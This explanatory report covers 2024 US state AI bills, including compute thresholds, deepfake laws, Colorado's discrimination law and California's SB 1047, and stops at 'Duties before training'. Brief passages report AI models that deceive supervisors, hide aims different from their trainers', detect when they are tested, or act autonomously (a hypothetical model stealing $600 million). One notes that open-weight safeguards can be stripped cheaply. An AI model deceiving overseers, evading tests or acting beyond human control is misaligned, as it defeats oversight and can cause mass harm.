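# State AI legislation in the United States in 2024 and how state lawmakers approach frontier AI risk

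## What is frontier AI risk, and how does a state make law on it?

Frontier AI risk is the danger that the most capable artificial intelligence (AI) models will cause, or help someone cause, mass death or enormous damage. In the United States, the states have done much of the lawmaking on this risk. Congress had passed no general AI statute by 2024. That year, legislators in most states introduced AI bills, hundreds in total, according to *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* (Bommasani, Singer et al., 2025), which Governor Gavin Newsom requested. Most of the bills addressed harms that people already suffer, such as faked sexual images or biased hiring software. A few addressed catastrophes that had not happened, which are harder to write rules about.

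### Frontier models and who answers for them

A foundation model is a general-purpose AI model that takes a lot of data and computing power to build and can be used in many applications. Frontier models are the most capable foundation models of their time, so the list keeps changing. The California Senate Judiciary Committee's *Safe and Secure Innovation for Frontier Artificial Intelligence Systems Act* (2024), a staff analysis of SB 1047, gave GPT-4, Claude 3 and Gemini Ultra as examples. A year later, Bommasani and colleagues' list included OpenAI's o3, DeepSeek's R1 and xAI's Grok-3, but none of the earlier three.

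*A Frugal AI Framework for India* (2026) finds that "frontier AI" still has no agreed definition. Some writers define it by capability relative to other models, some add risk, and some use the amount of computing power used in training. The Frontier AI Safety Commitments of the 2024 Seoul summit used relative capability, covering general-purpose models that match or exceed the most advanced ones. If a law used that definition, a company would find it hard to know before paying for a training run whether the law would apply, because "most advanced" depends on what its rivals release in the meantime.

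The organisation that trains a model is its developer. A deployer uses an AI system in dealing with the public, whether or not it trained the model. If a hospital answers patients through a chatbot built on GPT-4, the hospital is the deployer and OpenAI is the developer. How much control a developer keeps over a model depends on what it does with the weights, the numerical parameters that determine the model's outputs. OpenAI kept GPT-4's weights and sold access, which it could withdraw. Meta published the weights of Llama 3.3, making it an open-weight model. Anyone can run or alter an open-weight model, and the developer cannot recall copies and may not know who is using them.

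### Why lawmakers count computation

Drafters have usually decided which models a law covers by the amount of computation used to train them. A floating-point operation, or FLOP, is one operation on numbers in the format that computers use for fractions. During training, a computer processes a large body of data and repeatedly adjusts the model's parameters, and the total number of operations is the training compute. Heim and Koessler (2024) calculate in *Training Compute Thresholds* that an NVIDIA A100 chip, which can perform 312 trillion operations a second, performs about 1.9 × 10^20 in a week. At that rate, 10^26 FLOP, the figure in most American proposals, would take 10,000 such chips about a year, and longer in practice because chips seldom reach their rated speed.

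The argument for using training compute as a proxy for risk rests on three correlations. Researchers have found that more training compute lowers a model's loss, a measure of its prediction errors, in regular patterns called scaling laws. Lower loss tends to go with greater capability, and greater capability tends to bring greater risk, because a more capable model can do more harm if misused and more people come to depend on it. None of these correlations is perfect, so Heim and Koessler accept that compute is a very crude proxy for risk.

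Heim and Koessler defend compute thresholds on practical grounds. A developer can estimate training compute before training starts, and the company that rents out the chips can check the figure without seeing the model. Training compute also rises with spending. They estimate that the computing for a run of 10^26 operations costs about $70 million, assuming an optimistic rental price and excluding staff and earlier experiments, so a threshold at that level exempts universities and most start-ups. They recommend using compute as a first filter to identify models that deserve a closer look, then using tests of the model itself to decide what precautions it needs.

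SB 1047's author, Senator Scott Wiener, justified the bill's threshold of 10^26 FLOP in similar terms. According to the committee's analysis, he said the largest models of early 2024, which had used about 10^25 FLOP, did not yet have hazardous capabilities but showed warning signs, so testing should begin with the next size up. A coalition of industry associations led by the California Chamber of Commerce replied that any such threshold would be obsolete within a year and that a small malicious model could be more dangerous than a large responsible one.

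Later developments have supported much of that objection. Heim and Koessler had advised counting only the main training run, partly because later fine-tuning usually added only around 1 per cent to the total. *Frontier AI Auditing* (2026) reports that two other uses of computation have grown in importance relative to the main run: reinforcement learning, which is a further kind of training, and the computation a model uses while answering. *Beyond Training* (2026) gives the example of a capability that takes 10^26 FLOP of training in a model that answers in one pass, but might take only 10^24 in a model that reasons at length or tries many answers. None of the threshold rules the paper surveys attaches a duty to the computation a model uses while answering.

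Updating the compute threshold is also awkward because two trends call for opposite changes. Better algorithms get more capability out of each operation, which is a reason to lower the threshold, but cheaper chips bring smaller firms over it, which is a reason to raise it. Bommasani and colleagues concluded that lawmakers should not rely on training compute alone, and that if they use it at all, it works best as an easy first screen. Defenders of the threshold had originally proposed something close to this, but a first screen is of little use if dangerous models start to fall below the threshold.

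### Three kinds of catastrophe

State bills on frontier models focus on the same three risks. The first is that a model could help people without expert training make or use biological, chemical, radiological or nuclear weapons. The second is that it could find and exploit software flaws well enough to cripple power grids, hospitals or other infrastructure. The third is that it could act outside human control even without a malicious user, perhaps by deceiving the people who supervise it.

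Bommasani and colleagues draw on the *International Scientific Report on the Safety of Advanced AI*, the work of 96 experts led by the computer scientist Yoshua Bengio. The report treats scams, sexual deepfakes and bias as established harms. The evidence for AI-enabled hacking, biological attacks and loss of control is unclear but growing, and expert forecasts of their timing range from a few months to several decades. Bommasani and colleagues advise lawmakers to ask about marginal risk, meaning the danger a model adds beyond what people can already do with a search engine.

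By mid-2025 there was more evidence of frontier AI risk. OpenAI's o3 outperformed 94 per cent of expert virologists in one test, and the company wrote that its models were close to giving novices meaningful help with known biological threats. Anthropic put extra safeguards on Claude Opus 4 because it could not rule out the need for them. On control, researchers had seen models that appeared to share their trainers' aims while pursuing others, and models that could often tell when they were being tested. Bommasani and colleagues called these effects benign so far. In April 2026 Anthropic restricted its Mythos Preview model because of its skill at finding and exploiting software vulnerabilities, according to NPR's *Trump signs AI safety order seeking voluntary review of new models* (2026). Much of this evidence comes from the developers' own testing, and a high score on a virology test does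 not show that a model could help someone complete a weapon. Still, legislators in 2026 have much more evidence than they had in 2024.

Legislators in 2024 had largely expert opinion to go on. In early 2023 the Future of Life Institute, a non-profit, published an open letter calling on all AI laboratories to stop training systems more powerful than GPT-4 for at least six months, and on governments to impose a moratorium if the laboratories would not. Stuart Russell, co-author of the standard textbook on AI, signed it, as did Elon Musk and the Apple co-founder Steve Wozniak. No pause followed. Later that year the Center for AI Safety, another non-profit, published a one-sentence statement calling for "the risk of extinction from AI" to be treated as a global priority alongside pandemics and nuclear war. The signatories included the Turing Award winners Bengio and Geoffrey Hinton, and the heads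 of OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic.

The Senate committee's analysis quoted both texts as grounds for acting. They are good evidence that serious people were worried, including people with a commercial interest in continuing to develop AI. Neither contains an estimate of how likely a disaster is, and the second recommends no particular law. California's lawmakers had already endorsed the Asilomar Principles in 2018, a researchers' code that describes AI's risks as possibly catastrophic or existential.

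### The federal position in 2024

Companies had made voluntary commitments to the White House in 2023 and at Seoul in 2024. The closest thing to a binding federal rule was President Biden's Executive Order 14110 of October 30, 2023, published in the Federal Register as *Safe, Secure, and Trustworthy Development and Use of Artificial Intelligence* (2023). Biden used the Defense Production Act, a statute on industry and national defense, to direct the Secretary of Commerce to require reports from developers of the most powerful models. The reports had to cover their training plans, their security, who held the model weights, and the results of red-team tests, in which testers attack a model to find its flaws.

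Until the Secretary set other technical conditions, the reporting duty applied to models trained with more than 10^26 operations. The threshold for models trained mainly on biological sequence data was 10^23, a thousand times lower, in partial acknowledgment that small models can be dangerous. Owners of computing clusters also had to report if their machines could in theory perform 10^20 operations a second. At full capacity, a cluster of that size would perform 10^26 operations in a million seconds, or under twelve days.

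These reporting rules gave the government information but no power to stop a release. They also depended on an executive order that any later president could rescind, and President Trump did so on January 20, 2025, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Controlling Advanced Artificial Intelligence*. In his June 2026 order on testing frontier models, he asked for voluntary cooperation. SB 1047's drafters had copied the federal threshold before it was rescinded.

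### From bill to statute

A state needs no special grant of authority to legislate on AI safety because it already holds the police power, which the Supreme Court described in *NFIB v. Sebelius* (2012, reprinted by Miller Politics) as a "general power of governing". Congress, by contrast, must base each law on a power listed in the federal Constitution. In a 1905 Massachusetts case, the Court upheld compulsory vaccination under the police power as a reasonable measure for public health and safety. Federal law and the Constitution still limit this power.

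Bills become law in much the same way in every state. RepresentUs' *How Government Works* (2024) reprints an outline of the process by the National Conference of State Legislatures (NCSL), the legislatures' own association. The outline fits every state except Nebraska, which has only one chamber. In California, a member introduces a bill, and the chamber normally waits 30 days before acting on it, according to the California Energy Commission's *Overview of Legislative Process*. The Rules Committee refers the bill to a policy committee that deals with its subject. Staff write an analysis, the bill's author presents it at a hearing, supporters and opponents testify, and the committee passes, amends, holds or rejects it.

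A bill that would cost the state money then goes to a fiscal committee, Appropriations. Bills whose cost exceeds a fairly low threshold, between $50,000 and $150,000, generally go onto the committee's "suspense file", according to the California Budget & Policy Center's *How California Policies Are Made*. Twice a year, the committee announces in rapid succession which of several hundred bills will move on. The rest do not advance that year, and the chairs seldom explain why.

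In California, bills that pass committee go to a floor vote, where most need a simple majority, which is 21 of 40 senators or 41 of 80 Assembly members. The second chamber then repeats the whole process. If it amends the bill, the first chamber must agree to the changes, or a joint committee tries to settle the differences. The governor can then sign the bill, let it become law unsigned, or veto it. Two-thirds of each chamber can override a veto, but this almost never happens. Other states follow slightly different steps. In Washington, according to the Washington State Legislature's *How a Bill Becomes a Law*, the rules committee may send a bill with a major budget effect for fiscal review, and members can still rewrite it on the floor at second reading. Because legislators can amend a bill at so many stages, the text a witness discusses in April may be quite different from the one that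 reaches the governor in September.

Most legislatures do this work with far less time and help than California's. NCSL's *Full- and Part-Time Legislatures* (2021) sorts the fifty into three groups, using survey figures from 2014 and 2015:

| Type of legislature | States | Share of a full-time job | Average pay | Average staff |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Full-time | 10 | 84% | $82,358 | 1,250 |
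| Hybrid | 26 | 74% | $41,110 | 469 |
| Part-time | 14 | 57% | $18,449 | 160 |

California and New York are in the top row, and Utah and Wyoming are in the bottom row. Those totals cover all employees, few of whom are specialists. According to Williams, in *Overview of Legislative Staff and Staffing Structures*, Utah's fiscal office has a director, 15 analysts and support staff to cover the whole state budget. Time is also limited. NCSL's *2024 Legislative Session Calendar* (2024) lists sessions from January 3 to August 30 in California, January 16 to February 15 in New Mexico, and February 12 to March 8 in Wyoming. Montana, Nevada, North Dakota and Texas held no regular session that year. A committee with a month for its whole agenda is unlikely to work out independently whether 10^26 is the right number. It will probably borrow a figure from another state or rely on whoever testifies.

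The attorney general, the state's chief law officer, usually enforces the law and can sue a company on the public's behalf. Under the March 2024 text of SB 1047, the attorney general could ask a judge for an order to stop a violation, or for damages and penalties. That text also proposed a new state office to read developers' safety certificates and advise on possible violations. Without such an office, the attorney general's lawyers must find out what happened inside a training run themselves, and they depend on company reports and employees willing to talk.

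## What did state legislatures do about AI in 2024?

In 2024, legislators introduced AI bills in at least 45 of the 46 states whose legislatures held a regular session. About one bill in six became law. Most of the new laws dealt with deepfakes, which are realistic fake images, audio or video of real people. The most ambitious law, Colorado's act on automated decisions, never took effect. Very few bills concerned catastrophic risk, and none became law.

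### How many bills there were

Estimates of the number of state AI bills in 2024 range from about 400 to about 700. NCSL's *Legislatures Focused on AI in 2024* (2024), the notes to a podcast episode, gives the lowest figure, more than 400. BSA's *2024 State Summary on AI* (2024), from the business-software industry's trade association, counts 693. MultiState's *Artificial Intelligence (AI) Legislation*, a government-relations firm's tracking page, lists 635, although a newsletter from the same firm, *Summer School*, had reported 694 in September 2024.

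| Count | Bills | Enacted | Share enacted |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| NCSL, during 2024 | over 400 | no total given | – |
| MultiState, September 2024 | 694 | 80 | 11.5% |
| MultiState, final | 635 | 99 | 15.6% |
| BSA, final | 693 | 113 | 16.3% |

None of the three organisations prints its counting rules beside its totals, but their other figures suggest why the totals differ. NCSL keeps deepfake legislation on a separate web page from other AI legislation, according to its slides for New Mexico legislators, *Artificial Intelligence* (2024). BSA counted over 300 bills on deepfakes. Subtracting 300 from 693 leaves 393, close to NCSL's figure. The match could be a coincidence, since NCSL gave its number while it was still tracking the year's bills.

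Trackers also revise their lists. MultiState's count of introduced bills fell by 59 between September and the final count, presumably because the firm removed some that it decided were duplicates or not really about AI. That drop is about as large as the gap between MultiState's and BSA's totals.

MultiState and BSA used different lists of bills and counted different totals, but both found that roughly 16 per cent passed. Another 77 bills on BSA's list passed only one chamber, and about 500 passed neither. BSA had counted only 191 bills in total in 2023.

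NCSL reports that 31 states, Puerto Rico and the Virgin Islands "adopted resolutions or enacted legislation" in 2024. The number of states with a new AI law was probably lower than 31, because the count includes resolutions, which usually express a view or set up a study and do not bind companies.

### What the bills covered

Deepfakes were the main subject of state AI legislation in 2024. BSA found that 43 states considered bills on them and that 71 became law. If those 71 are among the 113 AI laws BSA counted, deepfakes account for 63 per cent of the AI laws states passed that year. About 24 per cent of deepfake bills passed, compared with about 11 per cent of other AI bills. Some deepfake bills restricted faked material in election campaigns, and others created civil or criminal penalties for using it to harass or defame someone. In one week in September, MultiState reported, California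 Governor Newsom signed three bills on political deepfakes, two on sexual deepfakes and two on unauthorised copies of performers. Nebraska legislators considering similar rules worried about free speech, an objection that litigants have since raised in court.

The next large group of bills concerned the government's own use of AI. In *Artificial Intelligence in Government*, a report for NCSL, Hooshidary, Canada and Clark (2024) counted over 150 such bills, while BSA counted just over 40, so their definitions must differ a great deal. A common approach was to require agencies to list the AI systems they use, which takes some judgment about what to include. Washington State reviewed 8,379 applications in 2023 and classed 129 of them as automated decision systems. Texas told its agencies to leave out AI built into ordinary products such as spam filters and spell checkers. Maryland's 2024 law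 also requires agencies to assess the impact of high-risk systems. Such rules are comparatively easy to pass because the legislature is directing the state's own employees.

Many states chose to study AI first. By September, 33 had created a group to do so or given the task to a standing committee. The groups often started with basic questions, such as what AI is and which agencies already used it. Alabama's task force learned that 26 of the 130 agencies that answered its survey used AI in some way. Texas officials described using it to search long child-support files.

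State AI committees paid little attention to catastrophic risks. *Regulating AI* (Migineishvili, Thakur and colleagues, 2026) examined the 18 reports that these committees had published by the time of the study. The reports covered both benefits and risks but consistently gave more weight to the benefits, and their discussion of risks tended to be brief and unspecific. The committees may have wanted to attract AI companies to their states, or they may have lacked the expertise to discuss the risks in detail.

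Employment and health care drew fewer bills of their own. In 2023, NCSL counted 15 bills on employment and 12 on health, compared with 50 on government use. But NCSL's tallies by subject for 2024 add up to 941, more than twice the number of bills it was tracking, so the average bill was counted under more than two subjects. Legislators also addressed hiring and medical decisions through general bills on "high-risk" AI. Twelve states considered such bills in 2024, and Colorado enacted one.

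### Colorado's law and its replacement

Colorado's law, SB 24-205, targeted algorithmic discrimination, in which an AI system unlawfully treats people differently based on race, sex, disability or another protected characteristic. It covered systems that made, or were a substantial factor in making, a "consequential decision" about someone's job, education, housing, loan, insurance, health care, legal services or access to government services.

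Under Colorado's law, a company that sells software for ranking job applicants and a Denver employer that buys it, for example, would both have had to take reasonable care to protect applicants from foreseeable discrimination. Colorado General Assembly's *Consumer Protections for Artificial Intelligence* (2024), the official summary, lists the steps that would have earned each of them a rebuttable presumption of reasonable care. A court would then have assumed that the company or employer had been careful unless the state showed otherwise.

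The seller had to give the employer enough documentation to assess the software's impact, publish a summary of how it managed the risk of discrimination, and warn its customers and the attorney general within 90 days of learning that the software had probably discriminated. The employer had to run a risk-management programme, complete an impact assessment and review the system every year. It also had to tell applicants about the software, let them correct wrong data, and let rejected applicants appeal to a human where technically feasible. Only the attorney general could enforce these duties, with penalties of up to $20,000 per violation.

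The Colorado bill's sponsor introduced it on April 10, 2024, and it cleared the legislature four weeks later, on May 8, after votes of 23 to 11 in the Senate and 41 to 22 in the House. It closely followed a Connecticut bill that had narrowly failed, because Connecticut's Senator James Maroney had organised a bipartisan group of legislators from many states who met by video every two weeks. Governor Jared Polis signed the Colorado bill on May 17 but publicly expressed reservations. Colorado's own lawmakers soon conceded that it needed amendment, and Alabama's technology secretary warned legislators in his state that it was "very punitive".

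The law was due to take effect on February 1, 2026. Legislators could not agree on revisions in 2025, so in a special session that August they postponed it to June 30, 2026. Elon Musk's company xAI sued in April 2026 to block it. In May the legislature replaced it with a narrower statute, SB 26-189. The bill passed eleven days after it was introduced, this time by votes of 34 to 1 and 57 to 6. Polis signed it on May 14, so the original law never took effect, as the law firm Morrison Foerster (2026) noted.

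SB 26-189 drops the general duty of reasonable care, along with the impact assessments, risk-management programmes and annual reviews. It keeps a right to know and a right to appeal. According to the Colorado General Assembly's official summary, *Automated Decision-Making Technology* (2026), the seller of the ranking software must document its intended uses, the categories of data used in training and its known limitations. The employer must give notice that it uses the software and, within 30 days of turning someone down, explain in plain language what part the software played. Until 2030, the attorney general must give a company 60 days to fix a violation before suing, if it can be fixed.

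Under the Colorado General Assembly's *Senate Bill 26-189* (2026), the human reviewer must have training and the authority to override the decision, and must consider the relevant evidence without simply deferring to the software. But the employer must provide this review only "to the extent commercially reasonable", which leaves room for argument about cost.

The new law also exempts a general-purpose chatbot if nobody markets, configures or intends it for consequential decisions and its acceptable-use policy forbids using its output for such decisions. This exemption is reasonable for a law about hiring and lending, but it means the law will have little effect on the companies that train frontier models.

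Most of the duties begin on January 1, 2027. The attorney general's office published draft rules on October 6, 2026, and said it would focus at first on "egregious and intentional violations". The U.S. Chamber of Commerce replied in *Comments on the Interim Draft Rules Implementing the Automated Decision-Making Technology Act* (Crenshaw, 2026) that this promise was not binding, and asked for at least twelve months between the final rules and the first duties. The January date still stood on November 20, according to *A view from DC* (Zweifel-Keegan, 2026). xAI's lawsuit could delay it, according to *Colorado AI Act Repealed and Replaced by Narrower Statute* (Davis Wright Tremaine, 2026).

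Colorado's law, which other states had studied as a possible template, has never applied to anyone. Supporters and critics therefore have no cases to show whether its duty of care reduces discrimination or whether it drives companies out of the state. The legislature passed this broad AI law in four weeks, but getting it into force has been much harder.

### Five narrower laws

The other prominent laws of 2024 each took on a smaller problem, and all five have lasted.

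Utah's SB 149 was the first state law written specifically for generative AI, the kind that produces text, images or sound. It makes a business liable when its AI breaks consumer-protection law without proper disclosure. The 2024 version also required businesses to disclose that they were using generative AI if a customer asked. The law created an Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy, which runs a "learning laboratory" where companies can test products while the state temporarily relaxes some regulations. The office uses what it learns to advise on future rules. The law took effect on May 1, 2024, and amendments a year later required disclosure in higher-risk conversations, such as those involving health data or legal advice.

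Tennessee, home of much of the American music industry, passed the Ensuring Likeness, Voice, and Image Security (ELVIS) Act. The state already gave people a right of publicity, which lets them control commercial use of their name and likeness. The ELVIS Act extended this right to voices, including simulated ones. It also lets people sue those who distribute a tool whose main purpose is to make unauthorised copies of someone's voice or likeness, so a tool's distributor can be liable as well as the person who posts a fake song. That wording probably doesn't cover general-purpose audio models. The act has been in force since July 2024.

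Illinois' HB 3773 amended the state's Human Rights Act. Employers may not use AI in hiring, promotion, discipline or dismissal if the effect is to discriminate against a protected group, and they may not use ZIP codes as a stand-in for race or another protected characteristic. They must also tell workers when they use AI for these purposes. AI Law Tracker's *Know Your AI Compliance Status*, a compliance vendor's page, lists the law as in effect since January 1, 2026. Illinois addressed some of the same discrimination as Colorado without requiring companies to prepare a new set of documents. It applied an existing prohibition to AI and put the obligation on employers alone, which may be why the bill met less opposition.

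California's AB 2013 requires developers of generative AI to publish documentation about their training data, including where it came from and whether it contains copyrighted or personal material. BSA objected that this could expose trade secrets. The requirement took effect on January 1, 2026, and xAI has challenged it in court. It applies to frontier developers too, but the public can learn little from a list of datasets about whether a model is dangerous.

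California's SB 942 applies to companies whose generative AI systems have more than a million monthly users. They must embed a hidden marker of origin in the images, video and audio their systems produce, let users add a visible label, and offer a free tool for detecting their own systems' output. The law does not cover text. The legislature later moved the start date from January 1 to August 2, 2026.

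### Catastrophic risk outside California

None of the trackers published a count of bills on catastrophic risk, and NCSL's list of thirteen subjects for 2023 did not include the subject. Legislative records show three such bills pending outside California in 2024, in Hawaii, New York and Vermont. There may have been others, but even ten would have been less than 2 per cent of MultiState's total.

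The Hawaii State Legislature's SB 2572, *Relating to Artificial Intelligence* (2024), addressed AI risk most directly. It refers to the 2023 open letters about existential risk and adopts the precautionary principle, which it defines to mean that an innovator must show that a product does no harm, and that government must regulate a substantial possible risk even when the evidence is speculative. The bill would have required anyone deploying an AI product in Hawaii to first submit "affirmative proof" of its safety to a new state office.

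The bill did not define "safe". One heading referred to prior written approval, but the text under it only required a company to submit proof, so a company could arguably have complied by submitting proof that nobody reviewed. The drafters left the size of the fine and the office's budget blank. They also used a broad federal definition of AI and set no minimum size or capability, so the same rule would have applied to frontier models and spam filters.

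The state's attorney general suggested fixes, including a definition of safety that weighed risks against benefits and an explicit requirement for the office's approval. Other officials wanted a different bill. In *Written Testimony of Douglas Murdock*, Murdock (2024), the state's chief information officer, wrote that AI was already in phones, cars and web browsers, that regulators would need years to catch up, and that there were too few experts to staff the office. He proposed rules that could have been harsher on companies than the bill. Anyone deploying generative AI would submit its internal controls for review, and distributors of harmful AI products would face strict liability, which means paying for the harm even if they were not careless.

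Nadine Ando, director of the Department of Commerce and Consumer Affairs, which was to house the new office, testified that her department also lacked the expertise and recommended giving the job to Murdock's agency. TechNet, a lobby for technology executives, objected that the bill could cover product recommendations, and the insurer State Farm asked for an exemption. Both Senate committees deferred the bill on the day of the hearing, February 15, 2024, according to Plural's bill tracker, *Relating To Artificial Intelligence* (2024). Murdock, TechNet and State Farm had all preferred the House companion, which a committee had already reduced to a proposal for a working group. Hawaii seems never to have set up that group either, since Migineishvili and colleagues found no AI committee there. A senator reintroduced the safety bill in January 2026, according to LegiPlex's *Relating To Artificial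 Intelligence* (2026).

New York's A8195, the *Advanced artificial intelligence licensing act* (New York State Assembly, 2023), proposed licences for high-risk advanced AI systems. Assemblymember Clyde Vanel introduced it in October 2023, and it carried over into the 2024 session. The department of state could have granted, refused, suspended or revoked licences, issued stop orders and demanded source code. A sixteen-member advisory council, with four members from the industry, would have commented on applications. The bill would also have banned certain systems.

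Parts of A8195 were about losing control of dangerous technology. The department would have had to write rules to prevent "uncontainment", the point at which so many people have copied a system's code that nobody can practically stop its use. If the code was public, the bill treated the platform hosting it as the operator, so a code-sharing website would have been responsible for models its users uploaded. This was an early attempt to deal with open-weight models, although the definition referred to source code, not weights.

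Most of the bill was much less focused. Its list of high-risk systems included autonomous weapons, but also credit scoring, patient records, targeted advertising and anything that assisted decisions in a government agency. New York would have needed a department to license a large part of its economy. LegiScan's *Bill Texts* shows that the bill went to the Assembly's science and technology committee on January 3, 2024, and died there. Vanel and his colleagues reintroduced it in January 2025 as *An act to amend the state technology law* (New York State Assembly, 2025).

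Vermont's H.711 would have set oversight and liability standards for developers and deployers of "inherently dangerous" AI systems. It had twelve sponsors and went to the House commerce committee on January 9, 2024. The official record, Vermont General Assembly's *An act relating to creating oversight and liability standards* (2024), shows no committee meeting on it. A successor, H.341, was introduced in February 2025 with "safety" replacing "liability" in the title. H.341 died on May 29, 2026, according to BillTrack50's *An act relating to creating oversight and safety standards* (2025).

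The failure of these bills is weak evidence that legislators had considered catastrophic risk and dismissed it. Only Hawaii's bill is known to have had a hearing, where witnesses mostly discussed the bill's breadth and who would run the office.

### Why lawmakers put present harms first

Legislators gave several reasons for being careful about AI in general. MultiState reported that many felt they needed to learn about the technology, wanted some protections without overregulating, and did not want their state to be an outlier. Senator John Albers of Georgia worried about ending up with fifty versions of the same law. These reasons could explain why most AI bills failed, but not why legislatures did so much more about deepfakes than about biological weapons.

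A better explanation is that many present harms resembled ones that existing law already covered. A sexual deepfake has a victim and a maker, and it closely resembles existing crimes, so a legislature can often extend a statute that police and judges already understand. Tennessee extended its law on publicity rights in the same way, and Illinois its law on civil rights. Sometimes no new law was needed. In September 2024 the Texas attorney general settled a case against Pieces Technologies, a health-care AI company, over its claim that its products made severe errors less than once in 100,000 times. The case relied on an ordinary law against deceptive trade practices. Hawaii, by contrast, had no statute it could extend to cover catastrophic risk, and no agency there wanted the work.

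A part-time legislator could also reasonably decide, on the merits, that known harms deserved the committee's few weeks. Deepfakes and biased software were already hurting people, so delay meant more harm, and a legislature could learn from complaints and court cases whether its law was working. Legislators had little but expert opinion to go on about frontier models, and a rule against a disaster that has never happened can burden companies for years without anyone learning whether it prevented anything.

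The main reply is that a legislature can improve a deepfake law after the first bad cases, but after a mass-casualty attack it is too late for the people who died. Even an unlikely disaster can justify precautions, since a one-in-a-thousand chance each year of losing $500 billion amounts to an average loss of $500 million a year. But nobody in 2024 had a defensible figure for the probability. So this is a good argument for fairly cheap precautions, such as testing and reporting by the largest developers, but a poor one for Hawaii's requirement that every AI product be proven safe.

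Laws on present harms do not also address catastrophic risk. A developer could have complied with Colorado's original law and all five of the narrower ones even if its model had helped someone make a pathogen. Addressing present harms also competes less with addressing catastrophic risk than it seems to. California's legislature passed its deepfake bills and SB 1047 in the same session. New Mexico's legislature, which met for a month, had a much stronger case for choosing between the two.

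BSA, whose members sell business software, urged states to concentrate on high-risk uses of AI. Its members have an interest in this approach because rules on uses fall partly on the customers who deploy a system, while rules on models fall on the companies that build them. But civil-rights groups without that interest also supported Colorado's law on uses.

Colorado's experience suggests that present harms are not inherently easier to regulate. Discrimination is a familiar legal problem with many victims, yet the state failed for two years to bring its AI discrimination law into force. The deepfake bills had the advantage of prohibiting a narrow act. The Hawaii and New York bills tried to regulate nearly every form of AI, and might have failed even without mentioning catastrophe. SB 1047 was much narrower, covering only the costliest models and a short list of disasters, and it was the only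 one of the four catastrophic-risk bills to reach a governor.

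## What would California's SB 1047 have required?

SB 1047 would have required developers of the most expensive AI models to write a safety plan before training, document their precautions, and withhold any model that posed an unreasonable risk of catastrophe. The attorney general could have sued developers who broke these rules, but developers would not have needed the state's permission to train or release a model.

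The Senate first passed the bill 32 to 1 on May 21, 2024, according to FastDemocracy's bill tracker page, *Safe and Secure Innovation for Frontier Artificial Intelligence Models Act*. The Assembly passed an amended version 48 to 16 on August 28, and the Senate accepted the changes 30 to 9 the next day. Bloomberg Law's *AI Public Safety Risk Legislation Sent to California Governor* (2024) reported the last two votes as 41 to 7 and 29 to 9, probably from early counts, but the official record, the California State Assembly's *Assembly Journal* (2024), lists all 48 ayes and 16 noes by name. Newsom vetoed the bill on September 29. An override would have taken 54 votes in the Assembly, six more than the bill had received, and 27 in the Senate.

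The final version of the bill is the California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 1047* (2024), enrolled on September 3. Legislators had amended it ten times by then, so descriptions from the spring are often wrong about what it contained.

### Which models the bill covered

The bill covered models whose training used both more than 10^26 operations and more than $100 million worth of computing power. The developer estimated this cost, which excluded salaries and data, using average cloud-computing prices at the start of training. A company that owned its chips therefore had to work out what renting them would have cost.

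Legislators added the $100 million cost threshold so that cheaper computing would not bring small companies under the bill, according to Brookings' *Misrepresentations of California's AI safety bill* (2024). Heim and Koessler's estimate of $70 million for 10^26 operations suggests that this threshold would have mattered from the start, because at that price a training run would have needed about 1.4 × 10^26 operations to cost $100 million.

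Falling training costs could also have exempted dangerous models from the bill. From 2027, California's Government Operations Agency would have set the compute thresholds by regulation, but it could not have changed the dollar figures, which would have risen only with inflation. If a developer had trained a very capable model for $90 million, only the legislature could have brought that model under the law.

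SB 1047 set separate thresholds for fine-tuning, which means training a finished model further on additional data. A company that fine-tuned a covered model with at least 3 × 10^25 operations, at a cost of more than $10 million, would have created a new covered model and taken on a developer's duties. A company that fine-tuned below those levels would not have had those duties. The original developer's duties would have extended to "covered model derivatives", which included unmodified copies, copies combined with other software, and some fine-tuned copies.

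The table applies the thresholds to six invented models.

| Model | Operations | Computing cost | Status |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| New model | 2 × 10^26 | $150 million | Covered |
| New model | 3 × 10^26 | $90 million | Not covered, because it cost too little |
| New model | 9 × 10^25 | $120 million | Not covered, because it used too few operations |
| Fine-tuned version of a covered model | 4 × 10^25 | $15 million | New covered model |
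| Fine-tuned version of a covered model | 2 × 10^25 | $12 million | Derivative |
| Fine-tuned version of a covered model | 10^24 | $500,000 | Neither, on a literal reading |

The last row looks like a drafting mistake. The bill counted a fine-tuned copy as a derivative only if the fine-tuning cost more than $10 million. In *SB 1047 August 15 Author Amendments Overview*, Calvin, a lawyer at the Center for AI Safety Action Fund, which supported the bill, explained that the threshold was meant to protect people who fine-tune open-weight models. But the bill could have protected them by leaving them out of the definition of a developer, while still counting their models as derivatives.

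The gap could have mattered because, as Brookings reported, people could strip the safeguards from the leading open-weight models of 2024 in 45 minutes for less than $2.50. If someone had used an altered model in an attack, the original developer could have argued that the bill did not cover the altered version. The attorney general would have had a good reply, since the bill also applied to harms that the original model "materially enabled", and the attacker could not have made the altered version if the developer had not released the original.

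### What counted as a critical harm

The bill listed three kinds of critical harm and left room for others:

- **Weapons.** Someone makes or uses a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon in a way that causes mass casualties.
- **Cyberattacks.** An attack on critical infrastructure causes mass casualties or at least $500 million in damage, and the model either carried out the attack or gave precise instructions for it.
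- **Autonomous conduct.** A model acting with limited human oversight causes mass casualties or at least $500 million in damage, through conduct that would be a serious enough crime if a person did it. The crime had to be one that requires intent, recklessness or gross negligence.
- **Comparable harms.** Other grave harms to public safety and security are of similar severity.

If a model had hacked into bank accounts on its own initiative and taken $600 million, that would have been a critical harm under the bill. A gang's use of a model's instructions to shut down hospital computers would not have been one if it caused $300 million in damage and no deaths. The bill did not define "mass casualties", so a court would have had to decide whether, say, twenty deaths were enough. It defined critical infrastructure by the effect of its loss in California, so an attack on another state's power grid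 might have counted only as a comparable harm.

The definition excluded harms from information that an ordinary person could reasonably get elsewhere. Calvin gave the example of a model that combines obscure virology papers into a usable plan for a weapon. Harm from such a plan would still have counted, because an ordinary person could not put it together. The exclusion resembles the question about marginal risk that Bommasani and colleagues later advised lawmakers to ask.

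The bill's exception depended on whether an ordinary person could get access to the information. *My takes on SB 1047*, a post on the forum LessWrong, objected that the "ordinary person" of tort law, the law of civil wrongs, knows very little, so a developer might be liable for information that programmers consider basic. But most basic programming knowledge is in any library. The bill's text did not settle the harder question of whether a technical paper was "accessible" to someone who could download it but not understand it.

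The definition also excluded harms to which the developer's model had not materially contributed. Calvin wrote that the developer would not have been responsible if an attacker could have built the dangerous system from scratch just as easily.

### Duties before training

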